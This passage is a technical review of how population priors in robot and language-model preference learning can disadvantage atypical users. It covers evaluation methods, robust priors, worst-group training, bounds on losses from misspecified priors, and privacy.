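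Users may also agree on what is dangerous but tolerate different amounts of it, a case Lin and Brown consider in an appendix to the paper. The only rule all these users share is the most tolerant user's limit. Suppose Ana accepts a robot 0.4 m away, while someone with a spinal cord injury needs 1.0 m to protect their wheelchair. Everybody agrees that 0.3 m is too close, but they disagree about distances between 0.4 m and 1.0 m. In that range the majority decides, and the safety theorem doesn't protect the wheelchair user.

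Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues for a popular compromise in which language models adapt to each person within safety limits that apply to everyone. She objects to pooling preferences because it serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people prefer each of three default settings and the three preferences are independent, only 22% want all three. The argument also applies to robots, but the same difficulty remains, because a designer who sets one safety limit for everyone has to decide whose tolerance it reflects.

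### Would atypical users be better off without a prior?

Removing the prior would hurt most people, including some atypical users, because the robot would start out knowing nothing about them. The user with a distance weight of 5 is two standard deviations from the mean, further than about 95% of people, yet the prior still reduces this user's error after one answer from 4.00 to 2.72. The prior starts to do harm after the third answer, but if the robot acts once after each answer, the early gain outweighs the later losses until the ninth answer. The prior hurts a user with a weight of 6 from the start, but only about 0.3% of people are that unusual. Sharing data within groups similarly helped the worst-off of Kim and colleagues' scripted users when labels were scarce.

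A robot also has to act before the user has answered any questions. Without population data, it uses whatever default its designer chose, which may reflect the preferences of a few engineers.

These are strong reasons to keep a prior, but they rely on averages. The early gains and later losses may fall on different people, and someone with an unusual need may lose on every task that involves it. Squared error also treats mistakes in opposite directions as equally bad. A robot that washes a person in bed wastes time if it presses too lightly, but causes pain if it presses too hard on a sore shoulder.

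In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed a bathing robot with this problem in mind. They asked people how much contact they would accept on different parts of the body and used the answers to give the robot a cautious starting policy. If a user says their stomach hurts a bit, the robot lowers its force limit there, moves away, and practises in simulation before touching them again. The researchers think one policy for everyone is not enough, because what people say they prefer can differ from what feels comfortable under real contact, and comfort changes with posture, clothing and fatigue.

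### Evidence from disabled, older and left-handed people

There is little evidence from real atypical users. None of the robot studies discussed here measured whether disabled, older or left-handed people fared worse with a population prior than without one.

Some studies did recruit such people, for other purposes. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, the study of adults with paralysis, used no data from other people. It considers learning from many users infeasible in this field because collecting the data would cost too much, which helps explain why so few priors include disabled people. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) recruited 18 people aged 74 to 90 to test communication with a robot during physical tasks. Only two had any experience of autonomous robots. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), seven of the 44 people who tried a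 wearable robotic hand were left-handed. Everyone wore it on the left arm, so any difference between left-handers and right-handers could be due to whether the hand was on their dominant side.

*GRACE* (Liu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained a shared network to predict how far a person can move their arm from a short vector summarising their scores on standard clinical tests. This is close to a population prior, though it describes ability instead of preference. The training data came from 11 healthy people aged 20 to 30, who stood in for disabled people. Each was measured with up to four arrangements of resistance bands, including one with no bands, which made 43 "users". An occupational therapist confirmed that the measurements resembled those of real patients. But bands can't reproduce pain, or what a person has come to want after years of living with an impairment.

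*Towards Online Robot Interaction Adaptation to Human Upper-limb Mobility Impairments* (2025) used a rigid link to block people's wrists. In the University of Michigan's *Merging autonomy with manual control for wheelchair users* (2025), engineers tested their self-driving wheelchair with able-bodied volunteers. Both are sensible ways to start, since a faulty prototype could injure somebody who can't move out of its way. But neither shows what wheelchair users or people with impaired arms would prefer.

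A simulation suggests that the choice of training users could matter. *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) trained robots to help simulated people stand up from a seat. When tested on people of different strengths, the robot that had practised with people of varied physical capability succeeded most often. The robot that had practised only with people at a quarter of full capability came second, ahead of the one trained only with fully capable people. Weaker people may have been better training partners because they were harder to help. The simulated people had no preferences, so the result applies only to physical ability.

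## Testing for atypical users and protecting them

Published studies show very little about which users are worse off with a population prior, so anyone evaluating a robot that uses one has to measure this directly.

### Before release

1. Pick test users at random and keep all their answers out of training.
2. Set aside whole groups as well. For example, fit the prior without anyone over 75, then treat older people as new users.
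3. For each test user, plot the robot's error against the number of answers, once with the prior and once with a flat one.
4. Report the average error of the worst-off tenth beside the mean.
5. Count the users whose error is higher with the prior.

Nobody knows a real person's true reward weights, so the error has to be something observable, such as the share of the user's held-out answers that the robot predicts wrongly.

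Testing a method only on its training users can hide a failure on new ones. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted Variational Preference Learning to language models whose training data stay on users' devices. A judge model compared the replies with those of a fixed baseline. For users who wanted helpful replies, the simple adaptation won 56% of comparisons with training users but 49% with new users, barely above the 48% for a single shared reward. For users who wanted harmless replies, its win rate fell from 84% with training users to 75% with new users, below that of the single reward.

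The table shows why the fourth step matters. It uses the kitchen robot's distance weight, with σ = 2 and τ = 1 as before. After four answers, the prior halves the mean error but leaves the worst-off tenth of users with a higher error than they would have without it.

| Answers | Everyone, no prior | Mean with the prior | Worst-off tenth with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 2.97 |
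| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

The tenth is an arbitrary choice. Kim and colleagues used the worst-off 30% for PREC, along with Nash welfare.

Chance alone makes some users look harmed, which can inflate the harm count. Suppose the prior neither helps nor harms any user, and the robot's versions with and without it disagree on ten of each user's test answers. The version with the prior will still do worse for about 38% of users. A simple check is to find the users who look harmed on half of their test answers and see whether they still do on the other half. A test on a small group can also miss real harm. If a tester tries the robot with 20 wheelchair users and the prior harms none of them, it could still harm up to 14% of wheelchair users (the 95% limit).

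The test users should also judge the robot's behaviour themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared replies that a chatbot wrote to their own questions with and without access to personal memories. With ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised reply 39% of the time and the unpersonalised one 42% of the time. When the chatbot used memories as much as possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. Automatic judges chose the personalised replies much more often than the users did, so a tester who relied on them would have overestimated the benefit.

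### How surprising are a user's answers?

Once deployed, the robot can check whether the prior fits each user. The surprise of an answer is −log₂ of the probability that the robot gave it beforehand. Suppose a new user answers six questions about unrelated features, and the robot had given each of those answers a probability of 0.2. The total surprise is 6 × 2.32 = 13.9 bits. If the robot's predictions were right, the expected total would be 4.3 bits (0.72 per question), with a standard deviation of 2.0, and the probability of six such answers would be 0.2⁶, or one in 15,625.

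The comparison with the expected surprise is essential. Six answers with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of only one in 64, but no other set of answers would have been more likely.

The robot also has to update its predictions between related questions. If 20% of users always want the wide pass, one in five will choose it six times in a row. A robot that predicted 0.2 each time would wrongly treat these users as 1-in-15,625 cases.

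A high surprise can mean that the user has unusual wishes or is pressing buttons at random. The robot can tell these two cases apart by repeating some of the questions. Suppose 1% of users want the opposite of what the robot predicts and answer accordingly 80% of the time, while 10% answer at random. The table gives the probability of each explanation after the six answers and after three repeats.

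| Evidence | Typical user | Atypical user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six surprising answers | 1% | 62% | 37% |
| Then three repeats, all matching | under 1% | 87% | 13% |
| Then three repeats, one matching | 3% | 29% | 68% |

As with training users, the repeats should be spaced out, and the robot should swap the positions of the two options so that somebody who always presses the left button contradicts themselves. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used this design to check people who rated the similarity of two texts. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale.

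Preferences may be less stable. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged the same replies again three days later, they preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply much better, and 59% where they had called it only slightly better. The robot should therefore repeat questions on which the user had a strong preference. Even then, it would take about 19 repeats to distinguish a careful user, who matches 74% of the time, from a careless one, who matches 50% of the time, with odds of 10 to 1.

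Other signs of carelessness can reduce that number. In the last of five experiments in *Careless responding detection revisited*, Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024) had 481 people complete a personality questionnaire twice and told some of them to answer carelessly the second time. The researchers then measured how often each index ranked a careless person as more suspicious than a careful one, where 50% is chance.

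| Index | Careless throughout | Careless in the last third |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise under a statistical model | 71% | No better than chance |
| Speed of answering | 92% | 68% |
| Consistency between similar questions | 93% | 81% |

Surprise is therefore a poor reason to dismiss someone's answers as careless. An index that measures distance from the typical pattern of answers did well too, at 88% and 81%, but it would flag careful people with unusual wishes. *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* notes that each index detects only one kind of carelessness, so researchers usually recommend combining several.

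A third explanation is that the robot's reward function lacks a feature the user cares about. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm estimate whether this was so while it learned the reward weights. Their model multiplies the reward by a number β, which sets how closely the user's behaviour should follow the reward. If β is low whatever the weights, no available reward function explains the user's behaviour. A careless user also produces a low β, so the robot still needs the repeats to tell the two cases apart.

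The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss a user's wish when the available features explain the user's input fairly well. Dora wants the robot on her right, but her answers stop being surprising as soon as the robot raises its estimate of her distance weight. The robot could detect the mistake only by varying its questions, for example by offering her a wide pass on the left.

### Priors that give way

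When a careful user's answers conflict with the prior, a heavy-tailed prior reduces the pull toward the population mean. The strength of the pull depends on how steeply the logarithm of the prior falls. For a bell curve with τ = 1, the slope at a distance x from the mean is x, so the pull grows without limit. A common alternative is Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has thicker tails and a slope of

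5x / (4 + x²)

One point from the mean, both slopes are 1. Six points away, the bell curve's slope is 6 and the t-distribution's is 0.75.

If a user's four answers about the distance weight average 9 and the population mean is 3, the bell-shaped prior gives an estimate of 6.0, halfway between the two, while the heavy-tailed prior gives 8.1. The table compares this user with two others, including Cleo, whose answers averaged 5. Its last column is for a mixture prior.

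| Average of four answers | Bell-shaped prior | Heavy-tailed prior | Bell curve plus a broad component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Cleo) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 8.7 |

The main drawbacks of a heavy-tailed prior are that the estimate no longer has a simple formula and that the robot also follows a careless user further from the mean. *Bayesian Heavy-tailed Models and Conflict Resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviewed 50 years of work on such models. There are formal proofs that heavy tails resolve a conflict by rejecting one source of information, but O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the proofs don't cover models as complex as those used in practice. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) shows that a t-distribution rejects a conflicting prior only partly, and slowly.

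The mixture in the last column combines the population's bell curve with a much wider one. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) describes this robust mixture prior, which medical statisticians use when an earlier trial may not resemble the current one. If the broad component starts with a share ε, its share after the answers is

ε × f_broad / [ε × f_broad + (1 − ε) × f_population]

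where each f is the probability density of the answers under that component. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses this formula to show that the influence of past data fades as the conflict grows. In the table, the broad component has a standard deviation of 5 and a starting share of 10%. Cleo's answers reduce the share to 7%, while an average of 7 raises it to 55% and an average of 9 to 99%.

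The designer has to choose the broad component's width carefully. With a standard deviation of 1,000, the component spreads its probability so thinly that it predicts no answer well. For the user whose answers average 7, its share would fall below 1% and the estimate would return to 5.0, removing the protection. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) cites the same warning about clinical trials.

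The designer can also leave the prior alone until the answers conflict with it. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a rule that adds the smallest broad component needed to make the data unsurprising at the 5% level. Cleo's prior wouldn't change. The user with an average of 7 would get a broad component of 11%, and the user with an average of 9 would get 21%. Most people keep the full benefit of the prior, but one typical user in 20 will trigger the rule by chance, and more will if the robot checks after every answer.

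All three methods come from general statistics and clinical trials, so the evidence that they would help a robot's users is indirect.

### Changing the training data or the training goal

A designer can also give rare users more influence on the prior by weighting their answers more heavily or recruiting more of them. Suppose 5% of training users are over 75, and their mean distance weight is 5, compared with 3 for everyone else. If the designer raises their share to 20%, the population mean moves from 3.1 to 3.4 and the variance rises from 1.19 to 1.64. The prior strength n0 falls from 3.4 to 2.4, so each new user has to give about one more answer to make up for the weaker prior. Weighting is free but can't make up for a very small sample, so the designer may have to pay for recruitment. Neither method is much help to people whose needs are unlike anyone else's.

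Another option is to train for the worst-off group instead of the average user. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, did this with language models. Their algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats these steps:

1. Draw an example from one group and measure the model's loss on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by the exponential of the loss times a step size, with a correction for the group's size.
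3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss, in proportion to the group's weight.

If one group's loss stays at 0.9 and the other's at 0.3, with a step size of 0.5, the first group's weight rises from 50% to 57% after one update for each group and to 95% after ten updates each. Training therefore focuses on whichever group the model serves worst. On survey data about opinions in different countries, this improved results for the worst-off groups and narrowed the gaps between groups.

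Worst-group training can reduce average performance, as Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 90% of users have a distance weight of 2, like Ana, and 10% have a weight of 4, like Ben. The single estimate with the lowest mean squared error is 2.2, which gives a squared error of 0.04 for Ana and 3.24 for Ben. Worst-group training would choose 3, where both errors are 1. Ben's error falls, but the mean rises from 0.36 to 1. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a compromise between average and worst-group performance. The method also needs group labels, and a group that answers at random will keep a high loss and receive training weight that can't help anyone.

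### Fallbacks and direct controls

If the prior keeps failing for a user, the robot can return to learning from that user alone. It could run one learner with the prior and one without it from the start, and follow the one that predicts the user's answers better. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026) studies systems that choose between several learners like this. In its experiments, one learner with a suitable model was enough to help a system recover from a wrong prior. The robot needs enough answers to compare the learners, and switching too early loses the prior's benefits.

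Learning from scratch doesn't help if a feature is missing. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot estimates the same β as in the work by Bobu and colleagues. When β falls below a threshold, the robot stops updating the reward and learns a new feature from the user. This takes more effort from the user, but it would let Dora teach the robot about sides.

Sometimes the quickest remedy is to let users set a preference directly. A wheelchair user who needs 1.0 m of space can enter that distance as a limit, so the robot doesn't have to infer it. The exoskeleton users who adjusted four timings by remote control needed 11 minutes on average, so people can set several preferences themselves if they can feel the effect. This works only if the designer anticipated the setting and the user can operate the control. The robot should also treat such a limit as fixed rather than average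 it with the population's answers.

### What a wrong prior costs over many decisions

A robot often learns while it acts, so a wrong prior affects both its behaviour and the data it collects. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied this for Thompson sampling. At each step, this method draws one set of rewards from the posterior and takes the action that is best for it. The researchers proved that over H decisions, using a wrong prior instead of the right one changes the expected total reward by at most

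2 × H² × ε × B

where B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two actions. The total variation distance ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event.

H appears twice because errors accumulate. The wrong prior can change each decision with a probability of up to 2ε, so after H decisions the robot's history may differ with a probability of up to 2Hε. With a different history, the robot can lose up to B points at every step. With ten decisions, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 points out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.05, the bound is all 10 points, so it guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed priors for which the loss grows with H² × ε, so nobody can improve the general bound by more than a constant factor.

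The bound is an average over users, which limits how well it protects atypical ones. If a prior leaves out a group that makes up 1% of users, ε is 0.01. Even if every member of that group loses all 10 points, the group adds only 0.1 points to the average loss over all users.

The researchers then asked how many earlier tasks, or users, a designer needs to learn a good prior. With bell-shaped priors, two observations from each user are enough, but the number of users their guarantee requires grows with the fourth power of the number of actions, mostly because the designer must estimate how the actions' rewards vary together. In a simulation with six actions and ten decisions per task, learning these correlations from 5,000 tasks gave results close to those of the true prior, while the results from learning only the averages levelled off well below that.

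Later work shows that the harm can be permanent. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) bounds the extra loss per decision from a wrong prior by

√(K/2 × D)

where K is the number of actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true prior and the robot's. This term doesn't shrink with the number of decisions, and the paper includes an example in which the loss persists. If the robot considers an action hopeless, it never tries it, so it collects no data that could correct the mistake. If the prior gives some users' preferences a probability of zero, D is infinite and the bound says nothing. Preference queries offer a way out, because a robot can ask about the wide pass without performing it.

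For a single person, Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, calculated the minimum loss from a confident but wrong prior in a hard case. In their example, a doctor must choose between eight doses of a chemotherapy drug, and the prior gives 80% of its probability to a wrong dose. Reaching 99% confidence in the right dose takes at least the equivalent of 30 treatment cycles at a dose one step away from the best, but a course has only 12 cycles. The same formula gives 20 cycles when all doses start out equally likely, and 40 when the prior gives the wrong dose 99%. The loss therefore grows slowly with the prior's confidence, but it may still exceed the time available. In their simulations of a whole population, the prior lowered the total loss even when the researchers biased its calibration.

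### Refitting the prior on its own users

A company will want to refit the prior as it gains users, but the prior has already influenced who stays and what the robot learned about them. Suppose 20% of new users belong to a rare type, and half of them stop using the robot before answering enough questions. If nobody else leaves, the refitted prior puts the rare type's share at 11%, so the odds against it rise from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1. The robot now takes longer to recognise the next users of this type. If three quarters of them leave as a result, refitting the prior to the remaining users in that new group raises the odds to 16 to 1.

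The prior can also become too narrow even if no users leave. Suppose each user gives four answers, and the company refits the prior to the robot's estimates instead of the answers. Partial pooling has already moved those estimates toward the mean, so they vary less than the users do. With σ = 2, the prior strength n0 rises from 4 to 8 after the first refit, to 18 after the second, and to about 60 after the third. A new user's first few answers then barely change the robot's estimate, although users differ as much as before. The company can avoid this by keeping the original answers and refitting the full hierarchical model to them.

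Missing data are harder to fix. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) examines prior data collected by a system that was already trying to choose good options. Such data contain few samples of any option that looked poor at the time. If that option is better for the new user, the prior ranks it too low, and the data provide little evidence to correct the ranking.

The company can have its robots choose a small share of their questions at random, keep a panel of users whose robots start without the prior, and ask people who leave why they left. Each precaution slightly inconveniences some users, but without these precautions the company can't tell whether a rare preference is disappearing from the population or only from its data.

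### Privacy

A person's preferences can reveal a disability, an illness or a fear, and unusual preferences are the easiest to trace to one person. Federated learning reduces how much information leaves the home. Each device trains a copy of the shared model on its own user's answers and sends the changes to a server, which averages them with the changes from other devices.

Koo and colleagues' full method combines this with user embeddings. Each device sends its model updates, the number of answers, and the mean and variance of the user's 32-number embedding. In the next round, other devices receive these summaries and combine them into a mixture prior, giving more weight to users who resemble their own. A second part of the method keeps different kinds of user apart, which helps prevent the posterior collapse seen in Variational Preference Learning. Each round takes about 18% longer than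 in a standard federated method.

The table shows how often the judge model preferred the replies to the baseline's.

| Method | Helpful, training users | Helpful, new users | Harmless, training users | Harmless, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single shared reward (FedBiscuit) | 47% | 48% | 79% | 78% |
| Simple adaptation of VPL | 56% | 49% | 84% | 75% |
| Full method | 65% | 63% | 94% | 91% |

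Koo and colleagues also varied the shares of the two kinds of user. When only two of ten users wanted helpful replies, the full method won 65% of comparisons on helpfulness, and the single reward won 44%. This is encouraging for minority users, but the study created its users by splitting an existing dataset into two known types. A robot's users may include people who resemble no other user.

The method keeps answers on the device but still exposes preferences, because each user's embedding summarizes what they want, and the method sends it to the server and then to other users' devices. Differential privacy, which adds enough noise to hide any one person's contribution, would give stronger protection. However, the noise hides rare preferences more thoroughly than common ones, so people with rare preferences, who have the most to fear from exposure, would also gain the least from the shared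 prior.

The company can estimate how many users the prior harms while keeping each user's result private. Each device can compare the robot's predictions with and without the prior and report only whether the prior did worse, reversing the true result at random a quarter of the time. A single report therefore doesn't prove whether the prior harmed that user. If the prior harms 8% of 1,000 users, about 29% of the reports will be "worse", and the estimated share of harmed users will have a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if every device reported its true result.
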